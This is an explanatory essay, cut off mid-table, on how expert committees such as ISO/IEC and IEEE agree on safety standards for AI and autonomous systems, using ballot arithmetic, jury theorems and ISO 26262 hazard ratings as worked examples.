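# How expert consensus produces safety standards for AI and autonomous systems

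## What a standard is and how a committee agrees on one

A technical standard is a document in which specialists set out an agreed way of doing something, such as cutting a screw thread, wiring a plug or testing a brake. A safety standard sets out an agreed way of dealing with hazards. Makers of cars, aircraft and factory machinery have followed safety standards for decades, and international committees now write them for artificial intelligence too. Governments cite standards in laws and buyers cite them in contracts, so wording that a few dozen people agreed on in a meeting can bind a whole industry.

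Two organisations in Geneva publish many international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers most subjects, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology. Each organisation's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Their shared vocabulary, ISO/IEC Guide 2, defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces this definition. ISO/IEC (2004) published the current Guide 2, and a review that ended in February 2026 confirmed it.

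Under that definition, a standard is voluntary until a law or a contract makes it binding. Laws, and the regulations that public authorities issue under them, bind even people who never agreed to them. A guideline is advice, which any ministry, trade association or professor can publish without asking others to agree. A company's own policy, including the safety frameworks that AI developers have written for themselves, binds only that company, whose managers can rewrite it at any time. These terms are easily confused. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards body HZN, for example, groups standards, codes of practice and regulations under the term "normative document".

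*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, describes how legislators turn a voluntary standard into a legal obligation by citing it. The European Union takes a softer approach. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to conform with the law that the standard supports, but it may prove compliance another way.

### From proposal to published text

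Suppose a national body wants an international standard for the emergency stop on wheeled robots that deliver parcels along pavements. Its proposal would follow the procedure in force since 5 October 2026, when a single rulebook replaced several overlapping ones. ISO/IEC (2026) published the rulebook as the 21st edition of their Directives, Part 1, and ISO (2026) explained the changes to its committees in a circular.

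The national body fills in a proposal form, names a project leader and attaches a first draft or an outline. The proposal goes to the committee that covers the field. Countries join a committee either as participating members (P-members), which must vote on its drafts, or as observers, which may comment and attend meetings. The P-members have twelve weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of the approving countries must also promise to provide experts, or four if the committee has fewer than 17 P-members. A country that votes no must give a reason or its vote doesn't count, but the secretariat is not allowed to judge the merits of that reason.

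A working group then writes the standard. P-members appoint most of its experts, but each acts "in a personal capacity" and not as a delegate, so a British expert can argue for wording that the British standards body later votes against. Outside organisations with a formal link to the committee (a "liaison") can also send experts. The experts may use AI tools for some of the work. ANSI's *ISO and IEC Publish Updated Guidance on the Use of AI* (2026) describes guidance on which uses are acceptable and on the responsibilities of the people involved.

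When the group agrees on a working draft, the draft becomes a committee draft, and all the committee's members get at least eight weeks to comment. Most of the argument should happen at this stage. National bodies send objections clause by clause, usually with replacement wording, and the committee must respond to every comment, though it doesn't have to accept them. The robot standard may go through several committee drafts, or none, since the chair can skip the stage after consulting the project's leaders.

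An enquiry draft then goes to every national body in the organisation, including those not on the committee, for a twelve-week vote. Many national bodies invite comments from the public in their own countries during the vote. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the working group changes the technical content, a final draft usually goes to a six-week vote. No further technical edits are made to the final draft, and any comments wait for the next revision. If a draft fails the enquiry vote, the committee can send it out for another vote or cancel the project.

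ISO and IEC cancel any project that has not reached the final approval stage after 36 months, though a project for an international standard can be extended once, by up to a year. A committee that cannot agree in time can instead publish a Technical Specification, which needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting. Competing Technical Specifications with different technical solutions can coexist.

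Each published standard has a "stability date", the end of the period during which users can expect the text to stay the same. For a first edition, this period lasts at most five years. The committee then confirms, revises or withdraws the standard, and each confirmation can extend the period by up to twelve years. ISO will use this system from May 2027 in place of its older systematic review. An AI standard confirmed in 2027 could therefore stay unchanged until 2039 unless the committee decides to reopen it early.

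### Consensus, and the arithmetic of a ballot

Until the enquiry draft goes out, a committee works by consensus, which ISO and IEC define, following their Guide 2, as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also try to take all views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments, but it does not have to be unanimous.

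The committee's leadership has to use judgement in applying that definition. It decides case by case which interests are concerned, and the chair, consulting the committee manager, decides whether an objector represents an "important part" of them. If a consumer group objects to the robot's stopping distance at three meetings in a row, the chair may conclude that one group does not amount to sustained opposition, record the objection in the minutes and move on. The leadership must try in good faith to resolve an objection that does qualify, but the committee can proceed even if that fails, and the objector can then only appeal. If the chair doubts whether a revised committee draft has consensus, a two-thirds vote of the P-members can decide.

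Once national bodies vote on the enquiry draft, "sustained opposition" no longer applies and counting takes over. The draft must pass two tests:

- at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour;
- no more than one-quarter of all votes cast, including those of countries outside the committee, are against.

Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes that come without technical comments. Suppose the robot draft gets these votes:

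| | In favour | Against, with technical comments | Against, without them | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 P-members | 12 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 other national bodies | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes that count | 15 | 6 | none | none |

Among P-members, 12 of the 16 valid votes are in favour, or 75%, which is above the required two-thirds. Across all countries, 6 of the 21 valid votes are against, or 28.6%, which is over the 25% limit, so the draft fails. If one of the two objecting countries that are not P-members had abstained, 5 of 20 votes would have been against, exactly 25%, and the draft would have passed.

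The two-thirds figure is a little misleading because, if only P-members vote, the limit of one-quarter against means that three-quarters must be in favour. The two-thirds test matters only when more than a quarter of P-members vote against but votes from outside the committee bring the overall share against down to a quarter or less.

Neither test sets a minimum number of votes. If 16 of the 20 P-members abstained and no other country voted, the draft could pass by three votes to one. ISO/IEC sensibly encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input or agreement at home, but this means an approved draft can have broad support or the support of only a few countries while many abstain. In AI standards work, members from the Global South often abstained because they took less part in the work, according to people Roberts and Ziosi interviewed.

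### Who sits in the room and who pays them

Committee members are mostly engineers, many of whom work for companies whose products the standard will cover. Safety assessors come from test laboratories and certification firms, which may later sell assessments of whether products meet the standard. Lawyers and compliance staff look for liability risks, and regulators look for wording they can enforce. Consumer organisations and trade unions represent the people who will live or work beside the product, but they attend only when they can afford to.

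Who takes part depends a good deal on money. ISO/IEC count the cost of a standard as the spending of the national bodies and the Geneva offices (funded mainly by members' dues), travel, and the value of the experts' time. Meeting hosts may not charge a participation fee, but the experts' time is the main expense, and their employers usually pay for it. One of the 50 AI standards experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed contrasted people "spending 80 hours a week in standardisation" on Big Tech pay with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in the process.

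These are insiders' impressions from a deliberately varied sample, and they are hard to check because the public record rarely shows who proposed or drafted a standard. The interviewees agree that civil society, small firms and the Global South are underrepresented. Their accounts also suggest that industry control is uneven. Some large technology companies are very active, but interviewees described several advanced AI developers, including OpenAI, as largely absent.

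How far money turns into influence depends on who holds the votes, and standards bodies differ on this.

**National delegations.** Countries vote on standards in ISO and IEC. They also vote in the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, which weight final votes by country size. Companies have no vote under this model, but a multinational can help shape several countries' positions by placing experts in their national committees. Some interviewees described this tactic.

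The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, runs many of its projects with individual experts who join and vote on their own behalf. At least 75% of the ballot group must return a ballot, and 75% of those voting yes or no must approve. Joining is easier than going through a national committee, but participants don't represent a position their country has agreed on.

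The American safety organisation UL writes standards under the rules of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Those rules divide voters into interest categories, such as producers, users and regulators, and on a panel for safety standards, no category can usually hold more than a third of the seats. UL 4600, a standard for driverless vehicles, came from such a panel. The cap prevents manufacturers from outvoting everyone else, but someone must still decide which category a consultant to manufacturers belongs in.

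Two committees of national delegations matter most for AI. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 writes international AI standards. ISO dates the committee to 2017, and ANSI provides its secretariat. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, its European counterpart, writes standards to support the EU AI Act. SC 42 has grown from 31 participating and 16 observing members in December 2020, as listed by ISO, to 45 and 25 in a later count by Roberts and Ziosi.

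### How drafting settles a disagreement

A committee that cannot agree on what is true can often still agree on a sentence. Take a clause from the invented robot standard:

> The robot shall come to a complete stop within 0.5 seconds of losing data from its forward sensor.

In ISO and IEC drafting, "shall" marks a requirement. An assessor with a stopwatch can fail a robot that takes 0.7 seconds. Now a maker of heavy robots objects that so sharp a stop would tip the load onto passers-by, a consumer group wants a limit of 0.3 seconds, and nobody has test data that would decide it. The editor has some well-worn ways out:

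- "The robot **should** come to a complete stop within 0.5 seconds…" The number survives as a recommendation, and a robot that takes two seconds still conforms.
- "The robot shall come to a complete stop within **an appropriate time**…" The duty to stop survives, but the manufacturer now proposes the time and the assessor has to argue about it.
- "**NOTE** Loss of sensor data can make it necessary to stop the robot." The sentence has become information, and no robot can fail it.

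Everyone can vote for any of these, so the record no longer shows any opposition, even though no one has learned how fast a robot should stop.

"Appropriate" can be a reasonable choice, though, because a single figure for a 20-kilogram robot and a 200-kilogram one might be bad engineering. If the clause also required the manufacturer to record the chosen time and justify it with test results, an assessor might learn more than from knowing only that the robot met a 0.5-second limit. But a reader of the published text cannot tell whether the committee chose the word for engineering reasons or as a concession. The drafts and comments would help, but ISO keeps SC 42's working documents behind a login.

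ISO (1976) defined a standard as a document "based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience". The current Guide 2 moves those words from the definition to a note, under which standards "should" have such a basis. The definition still requires consensus and approval by a recognised body, but a document can meet it without any particular evidence behind it.

### What a standard can fix

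Standards also differ in what they specify. Some define **vocabulary**. ISO/IEC 22989, for instance, defines basic AI terms, including bias and fairness. A product can't pass or fail a list of definitions, but the definitions affect every requirement that uses them. If "stop" means any speed below walking pace, for example, the half-second rule becomes much easier to meet.

Other standards specify a **production process**, the steps an organisation takes while it makes or runs a system. ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on managing AI risks, is an example. In the robot standard, a clause of this kind would require the manufacturer to list the ways the sensor can fail before anyone designs the brake.

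An **assessment method** specifies how to measure or judge something. ISO's list of SC 42 projects includes a draft, ISO/IEC 4213, on measuring how well AI systems perform tasks such as classification and recommendation. A shared method lets two laboratories compare results, but it does not set how good a result has to be.

A **performance threshold** is the value a system must meet, such as 0.5 seconds. Committees can agree on thresholds fairly easily for shipping containers, but much less easily for AI, where setting the number often involves a legal or moral choice. Roberts and Ziosi cite the American "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate for a protected group below 80% of the most favoured group's rate may indicate discrimination. If hiring software shortlists 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 70%, which is below the threshold. One interviewee pointed out that a system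 following this rule would be illegal to deploy in the United Kingdom. An international committee can agree on how to calculate the ratio far more easily than on whether the threshold should be 80%.

These distinctions matter most during conformity assessment, which is the checking of a product, process or organisation against a standard's requirements. The manufacturer, a customer or an independent body can do the checking. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide for people who draft standards, separates requirements for the thing being assessed from the methods for checking it, and both from the rules for running an assessment scheme. A standard can cover one of these well and omit the others. The robot clause with "an appropriate time" sets a requirement but gives no method for checking it, so two honest assessors could reach opposite verdicts on the same machine.

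The checking can also produce two kinds of evidence. Process evidence, such as the signed list of sensor failures, the minutes of the design review and the training records, shows that people followed prescribed steps. Product evidence shows how the finished system behaves, for example in a thousand emergency stops on wet and dry pavement, with the time of each recorded. A team can complete every form and still ship a robot with a weak brake. If nobody on the team considered ice, the robot could still pass a thousand stops in June, and the failure list with no entry for ice would be a better warning than the test results.

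Process requirements are easier to agree on than test limits and go out of date more slowly. For much the same reason, Roberts and Ziosi recommend that the formal standards bodies concentrate on process and management standards for AI and leave detailed technical specifications to faster-moving organisations. If committees follow that advice, a certificate of conformity for an AI system will mostly attest to how an organisation works. How much that reveals about the system's behaviour depends on whether the prescribed steps produce safer systems, which a committee cannot settle by voting.

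## What agreement among specialists can show

A committee's vote for a clause may be good evidence that the clause is true. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet showed how strong this evidence can be when a group decides by majority between two answers, one of which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out the two premises of his jury theorem. Every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and whether one member is right is independent of whether the others are, like separate tosses of one biased coin. If both premises hold, the probability that the majority is right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

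Suppose 15 experts must decide whether the delivery robot can stop within half a second without tipping over, and each expert is right about such questions 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least eight members are, and the binomial formula gives the probability:

P = Σ (from k = 8 to 15) C(15, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(15−k) ≈ 0.95

So 15 fairly fallible people, voting independently, get the answer right about 95% of the time.

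### When experts share a mistake

Experts rarely make independent mistakes. They share evidence, concepts and methods, and sometimes work in the same hot or noisy room, all of which push their judgements in the same direction. Members of a working group also spend months persuading each other. A secret ballot stops people copying each other's votes, but it doesn't help if they have all read the same misleading report.

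Suppose that half the time the 15 experts judge independently, as before, and half the time they all follow a single source, such as one laboratory's brake tests, which is right 70% of the time. The majority is then right about 82% of the time (0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 70%). Adding members cannot raise that figure above 85%, because half the time they would all follow the same source and be right only 70% of the time.

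In this model, a unanimous committee is right only about 70% of the time. Independent members almost never agree completely (all 15 are right about once in 210 votes), so a unanimous vote nearly always means that everyone followed the source. A 12–3 vote can only happen when members judge for themselves, and the majority is then right more than 99.9% of the time. Real committees don't switch so cleanly between the two modes, but ISO's procedure requires the leadership to try to resolve serious objections before the vote. An outsider therefore learns less from that vote than from 15 opinions written down at the start.

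Theorists have tried to defend the theorem by holding constant the influences that voters share. If the laboratory's tests were faulty, for example, the experts' remaining errors may well be independent. But the theorem also assumes that each expert is more likely to be right than wrong, and experts who rely on faulty tests are probably wrong. If each of 15 members is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right in 0.4% of cases, and a larger committee does even worse.

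Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) used more defensible premises to prove a more modest theorem, that large groups are fallible but still more likely to be right than small ones. For example, suppose each expert is right 80% of the time on five questions out of six, and 20% of the time on the sixth, where the shared evidence is misleading. Each expert is still right 70% of the time on average. The table compares this case with the two earlier ones.

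| Committee members | All independent | Half the time, all follow one source | One question in six misleads everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 77% | 79% |
| 15 | 95% | 82% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 85% | 83% |

When members share the same errors, enlarging a committee of 15 improves its accuracy by less than three percentage points, however many people join. Paying a second laboratory to repeat the brake tests could easily improve it more.

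### An objection that only one member can make

The jury theorem also assumes that all members answer the same question with the same skill. A standards committee invites a brake engineer, a radio specialist and a lawyer because their skills differ. Suppose the robot's sensor fails near a certain type of phone mast, and only the radio specialist could know this. The other 14 members don't know the flaw exists, so the 70% reliability figure doesn't apply to them on this question. Their agreement is no evidence that the robot is free of the flaw, and a majority vote would overrule the only member who knows about it.

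The committee catches the flaw only if the radio specialist attends, notices the problem in the draft and keeps objecting after colleagues first dismiss the concern. If the probabilities of these steps are 80%, 90% and 70%, the committee catches the flaw about half the time (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504). Adding a second radio specialist who acts independently would raise that figure to about 75%, while adding a hundred brake engineers would not change it.

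Consensus procedures help the lone specialist because the committee must respond to every comment on a committee draft. But a published standard doesn't show which issues the committee missed because no member had the relevant expertise. Outside readers need to know who took part to judge the standard, which is one reason people argue over the membership of the committees writing standards for the EU AI Act.

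The other members also have to understand the objection. In *Expertise Revisited I*, the sociologists Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to talk fluently with those who do it. A person can acquire interactional expertise through long conversation, without ever practising. Collins and Evans argue that peer review would be impossible without it, and that it also matters in committees, where specialists have to coordinate with people whose jobs they don't do.

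One of their examples is an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, the American gravitational-wave project. Barish was confident about building detectors four kilometres long because a 40-metre prototype had already brought noise down to roughly the level required, and he expected the extra length to provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins, who is not a physicist but had spent years among physicists, asked whether the prototype had used the optical configuration that the large detectors would need. It had not. He then asked whether the new configuration might bring new sources of noise. Barish answered, "Of course", but called this a technical problem rather than a fundamental one.

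Collins had found a real gap in an expert's argument, though not necessarily a fatal one, but he had drawn on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist. It is less clear how much expertise someone can gain through conversation alone. After nearly a decade in the field, Collins passed as a gravitational-wave physicist in a question-and-answer test, but the test excluded mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious differences of style. Few committee members can spend that long learning a field. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make people feel they understand a subject when they don't. This is a particular danger on a committee, because members who feel they understand may stop asking questions.

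### Working together without a shared theory

Specialists can cooperate without agreeing on much. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) examines the early decades of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology in Berkeley, California. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted to show how changing environments drive evolution, while its patron, Annie Alexander, wanted a record of California's disappearing wildlife. The amateur collectors enjoyed camping and cared about conservation, the trappers wanted money, and the university wanted prestige.

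Grinnell gave collectors a standard form to fill in and strict rules for preserving each animal and recording where and when they caught it. He didn't try to convert them to a theory of evolution. The rules didn't always work. Alexander complained of broken skulls, because hardly any trapper would give up "whacking" the animals on the head. But amateurs who knew little biology could follow most of the instructions, and professionals could use what they sent in.

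Star and Griesemer call things like the collectors' form "boundary objects". A boundary object is flexible enough for each group to use in its own way, but stable enough for all groups to recognise as the same thing. Their other examples include the museum's collection, which anyone could draw on for their own purposes, and the outline of California, which amateurs filled with trails and campsites and biologists filled with ecological zones. The concept of a species worked similarly because it was vague enough to serve both groups.

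In the robot standard, the word "hazard" might let specialists work together even if they understand it differently. An engineer can read it as a failed component, an insurer as a likely claim and a regulator as grounds for a recall, and all three can fill in the same hazard table. Their agreement on the table shows that they can work with it, just as Grinnell's labels made specimens comparable whether or not he was right about evolution. The agreement doesn't show that they believe the same things about robots, or that the table captures what makes a robot dangerous.

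Star and Griesemer describe their study as suggestive rather than conclusive. It covers one museum, and the surviving records cover its director and patron more fully than the trappers. Still, they usefully distinguish standardising methods from standardising theory. A committee can agree on how to do something even if its members disagree about whether or why it works.

### Waiting for the other side to give up

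The discussion so far has assumed that committee members want only the right answer, but many also want the answer their employer prefers. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) models this kind of committee as a war of attrition, a contest in which each side holds out until one gives up.

In Farrell and Simcoe's model, two sides each have a proposal, and each knows the quality of its own but not of its rival's. They can't compromise or pay each other. When one side concedes, the committee adopts the other's proposal, of quality q. The winner then receives W × q and the loser L × q, where W is larger than L. Vested interest is v = (W − L)/L, so when v = 1 the winner gets twice as much as the loser.

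A side with a good proposal gains more by winning, but its own quality makes no difference to what it gets by conceding. It therefore holds out longer, and the side with the worse proposal gives up first. In this model, consensus does pick the better standard, but it takes time to do so. If the losing side has quality q, the share of the standard's value that survives the wait is

δ(q) = [K(q)/μ]^v

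where μ is the average quality of proposals and K(q) is the part of that average contributed by proposals at least as good as q. If qualities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this simplifies to (1 − q²)^v. With v = 1, the wait destroys 25% of the value when the losing proposal scores 0.5, and 64% when it scores 0.8. The most wasteful fights are therefore between two good proposals, where the choice matters least.

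Farrell and Simcoe compare this contest with tossing a coin at the start and with letting a neutral member break the deadlock. The neutral member doesn't know which proposal is better, but can wait for the weakest to drop out and then choose at random. The next table applies their formulas to the evenly spread qualities and gives the average quality of the chosen standard, reduced to account for delay.

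| How the committee chooses | Winner gets twice the loser's share | Winner gets three times the loser's share |
|---|---|---|
| Best proposal, no delay (ideal) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| War of attrition | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Immediate coin toss | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| War of attrition with a well-timed neutral tie-breaker | 0.57 | 0.55 |

When the winner gets three times the loser's share, the committee would do better to toss a coin than to argue until someone gives up. This result assumes that only the quality of a proposal makes its sponsor patient. Farrell and Simcoe acknowledge that small firms are often keener than large ones to have any standard at all, so large firms may win by outwaiting them. The model also excludes the vague wording that real committees often use to escape a deadlock.

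Outsiders have difficulty telling why someone is holding out. In the minutes, the radio specialist with the phone-mast problem could look much like a competitor trying to cause delay. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 2004 account of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to that account, the IETF had no effective way to deal with an individual who was blocking progress while still giving a fair hearing to someone with a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

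In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) looked for this kind of delay in the IETF's records. He examined 2,601 drafts that 249 working groups considered between 1993 and 2003, as the internet was becoming a big business. Drafts that became proposed standards took an average of 774 days, but that average can't show that anyone was stalling, because hard technical problems also take time.

Simcoe therefore needed a comparison group. The IETF also publishes informational and experimental documents, which go through the same process as standards but don't receive the IETF's endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. These took 595 days on average. Simcoe measured commercial interest by the percentage of email domains on each group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net, which he nicknamed the "suit-to-beard" ratio. If commercial groups were slow only because their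 technology was complicated, both their standards and their other documents should have taken longer.

Simcoe estimates that each extra percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to the comparison documents. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight months of additional delay. Comparing only documents from the same working group lowers the estimate to 5.4 days, while correcting for the possibility that authors moved controversial drafts to the unendorsed track raises it to 12.3. The gap in time between standards and comparison documents was also about five months wider for authors from universities and non-profits, perhaps because they had less to offer in a bargain.

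This is good evidence that commercial stakes slow committees down. It is much less clear whether the extra time improves the standards. In earlier drafts, Simcoe found that standards that took longer were also cited more, but this might be because people argue longer over important standards and also cite them more. Delay can be worthwhile, for example when it gives a committee time to finish a brake test or a lone specialist time to win people over, but products go on sale without a common standard in the meantime.

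Both economic studies concern compatibility, where Farrell and Simcoe can reasonably assume that either proposal is better than nothing. A bad safety standard, however, can be worse than none if buyers take it as proof that a product is safe. Safety committees therefore have reason to take longer than the coin-toss result suggests, but only if they spend the time on evidence.

### What "objective" means

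People often call an assessment objective because it follows an agreed standard, but agreement makes it objective more easily in some senses of the word than in others. The modern sense appeared in dictionaries of the major European languages only around 1850, according to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science. Scientists were then adopting photography, self-registering instruments and machines that measured each observer's personal error. The historian Daston, in *Objectivity and the Escape from Perspective*, separates three ideas the word now covers, and each has a counterpart in testing the robot.

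A claim has **truth about the object** when it matches how the object behaves. For example, the claim that a robot stops within half a second when its sensor fails on a street is true if the robot does so. Daston calls this ontological objectivity, the fit between theory and the world. The corresponding term in assessment is validity, the degree to which a result is correct.

Daston's "aperspectival" objectivity means removing individual quirks. Its nearest counterpart here is inter-rater reliability, which is how far different assessors using the same method get the same result. For example, two assessors who time the same stop should report the same figure.

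A rule can also limit personal discretion, which is close to what Daston calls mechanical objectivity. If the standard requires assessors to film the wheels and count the frames until they stop turning, the result doesn't depend on anyone's impression of whether the stop was "prompt".

An assessment can be objective in one of these senses but not in the others. If every laboratory buys the same badly calibrated camera, the assessors will agree on the wrong stopping time. A detailed scoring table limits assessors' discretion, but they may still enter different scores, as raters of car hazards have done. An experienced mechanic may correctly hear that a brake is worn but be unable to explain how they can tell or teach a colleague to hear it.

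A committee needs only discussion to write a rule that limits assessors' discretion. Finding out whether assessors agree requires giving several of them the same robot and comparing their reports. Someone must also check the reports against what robots do on real streets to find out whether they are true. A well-informed committee may predict the results of both tests correctly, but its agreement can't replace them.

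### Agreement for its own sake

A defender of standards bodies could reply that much of this judges consensus by the wrong test. Condorcet's theorem assumes that one alternative is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call its main metaphysical assumption. That assumption doesn't hold for a choice such as the shape of a plug. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, treat negotiation in a consensus body as one of four ways to make products work together, alongside letting users choose for themselves, following a leader, and using converters or several systems at once. A compatibility standard is useful because everyone follows it, so the committee doesn't have to discover a correct answer.

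Consensus can also make a rule legitimate, even if the rule might be wrong. People may accept a standard they dislike if they had a fair chance to argue against it, just as they may accept the result of an election their side lost.

This reply is persuasive for some clauses of a safety standard. It hardly matters which side of the robot has the emergency stop button, as long as passers-by know where to find it. How much risk pedestrians should bear for the sake of cheaper deliveries is a question of values, and a process that the affected people accept is a reasonable way to settle it. But a fair process doesn't change how far a loaded robot slides on ice. All these clauses are approved in the same ballot, and readers can't tell from the published text which ones rest on evidence, convention or a political choice.

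In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans argue for keeping expertise separate from political rights. They illustrate this with the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in north-west England, who had no scientific credentials but had practical expertise that government scientists lacked. This expertise gave the farmers a claim to be heard, in addition to any claim based on what they stood to lose.

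A wheelchair user could sit on the robot committee to represent wheelchair users' interests or to contribute knowledge of how wheelchairs move. If the other 14 members outvote that person on how much inconvenience is acceptable, they have settled a political disagreement, perhaps fairly. But they may be wrong about the facts if they outvote the same person on whether a wheelchair can get past a parked robot.

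## Rating hazards in cars under ISO 26262

Carmakers can't develop every electronic part of a car with the same care as the brakes. ISO 26262, the industry's standard for functional safety, sets a procedure for deciding which parts need the most care. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronics working properly. It covers a car that brakes on an empty road because a control unit has failed, but not a car that skids on ice with every part working. ISO published the standard in 2011 and revised it in 2018.

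Engineers call the procedure hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). A team lists the ways a function could go wrong and pairs each with a driving situation, such as unwanted braking on a motorway. Experts rate each pair on three scales and look up the resulting grade, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), in a table. Level D calls for the most rigorous development and level A for the least. Below A comes QM ("quality management"), which means the company's ordinary quality controls are enough.

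Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017), in *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, set out the scales from the 2011 edition:

| Class | Severity (S): injuries the event could cause | Exposure (E): how often drivers meet the situation | Controllability (C): share of people who could avoid the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | practically never | practically everyone |
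| 1 | light or moderate | less than once a year for most drivers | 99% or more |
| 2 | severe, but survival is probable | a few times a year for most drivers | 90% or more |
| 3 | fatal, or survival is uncertain | once a month or more | less than 90% |
| 4 | (no such class) | almost every drive | (no such class) |

Exposure measures how often the situation arises, not how often the electronics fail. Controllability covers the driver and anyone else who might prevent the harm, such as the driver behind. If a rating is zero on any scale, the event needs no ASIL. The remaining classes combine as follows:

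| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1, E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2, E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2, E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S3, E1 | QM | QM | A |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E3 | A | B | C |
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |

The table is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM, which means no safety grade is needed. Only one of the 36 combinations reaches D, and half are QM. One step on any scale counts as much as one step on another, so an event that could kill someone is rated QM if the situation arises less than once a year and at least 90% of people could avoid the harm. Whether this weighting is fair is a value judgement, which the committee made once for every carmaker that uses the table.

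### A car that brakes for nothing

Suppose a fault in the control unit for automatic emergency braking makes a car brake hard at 120 km/h on a motorway, with nothing ahead and traffic behind. One team of experts reasons that a rear-end crash at that speed can kill (S3), that drivers are followed by other traffic on a motorway during almost every trip (E4), and that fewer than 90% of following drivers would react in time (C3). The ratings add up to 10, so the braking function gets level D.

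Another team agrees that the crash could kill. But it counts only drives in fast, dense traffic, which it thinks the average driver meets a few times a month (E3), and it expects at least 90% of the drivers behind to brake or swerve in time (C2). Its ratings total 8, which gives level B. Neither team has broken a rule, and in this example the exposure rating depends heavily on how broadly a team describes the situation. Khastgir and colleagues complain that ISO 26262 offers sample tables but no method for working out the ratings.

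Small disagreements of this kind add up. Suppose the right ratings for some event are S2, E3 and C2, and that a team has a 70% chance of getting each one right, a 15% chance of going one class too high and a 15% chance of going one too low. The team then gets the right grade only 44% of the time (0.7³ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.15² ≈ 0.44), and about a fifth of those correct grades result from two errors cancelling out.

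The grade determines how much work follows. For software, it changes which tests the standard recommends for each unit, meaning each small piece of code that engineers can test separately:

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the unit meet its requirements? | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Does it exchange data correctly with other units? | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Fault injection | + | + | + | ++ |
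| Resource usage | + | + | + | ++ |
| Back-to-back comparison of model and code | + | + | ++ | ++ |

(++ means highly recommended, + means recommended.)

In fault injection, engineers feed the software deliberate errors, such as an impossible wheel speed, to see how it responds. A resource usage test checks that the software doesn't run short of memory or processing time. In a back-to-back comparison, engineers run the same inputs through their design model and the finished code and look for differences. Khastgir and colleagues say this comparison adds considerable cost. All three tests drop from highly recommended to recommended when the braking function's rating falls from D to B.

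For software, the level governs how thoroughly engineers work but sets no numerical limit on how often the finished program may fail. A carmaker's conformity is therefore mainly process evidence, showing that its engineers took the steps that match the level. If the experts chose the wrong level, the engineers may have correctly followed steps that were wrong for the hazard.

### Twelve experts and a driverless pod

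Researchers can test whether ratings are repeatable by asking the same people twice, or by giving the same hazard to different teams to check inter-rater reliability. *Confidence and Reliability in Driving Simulator Based Expert Reviews of ADAS Controllability* (2015), a Munich study of driver assistance, used the first method. It examined how consistently 15 experts rated simulated driving situations and compared their judgements with those of 49 ordinary drivers.

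Khastgir and colleagues chose the latter. They brought together 12 practitioners from North America and Europe, nine of whom worked for suppliers to carmakers. Eight had taken part in ISO's committee discussions about ISO 26262, so the group was as likely as any to apply the standard consistently.

The experts sat at three tables of four and rated a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, an emergency stop button, and no steering wheel or pedals. Each table had to agree on ratings for two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and the pod braking without reason. The experts did this in four 25-minute rounds. The organisers reshuffled the tables after rounds one and three but kept the same moderator at each.

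After round two, the organisers gave the experts rules for rating severity and controllability. The severity rules assign a class to each combination of obstacle type, obstacle speed and pod speed. The controllability rules use the pod's speed, its emergency braking, its distance from the obstacle and the time left before a collision. The organisers told the experts not to question whether the rules were valid, but left them free to interpret the rules.

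| Round | Rules? | Pod hits pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2 | no | QM, C, C | QM, A, A |
| 3 | yes | three grades, two levels from lowest to highest | three grades, two levels from lowest to highest |
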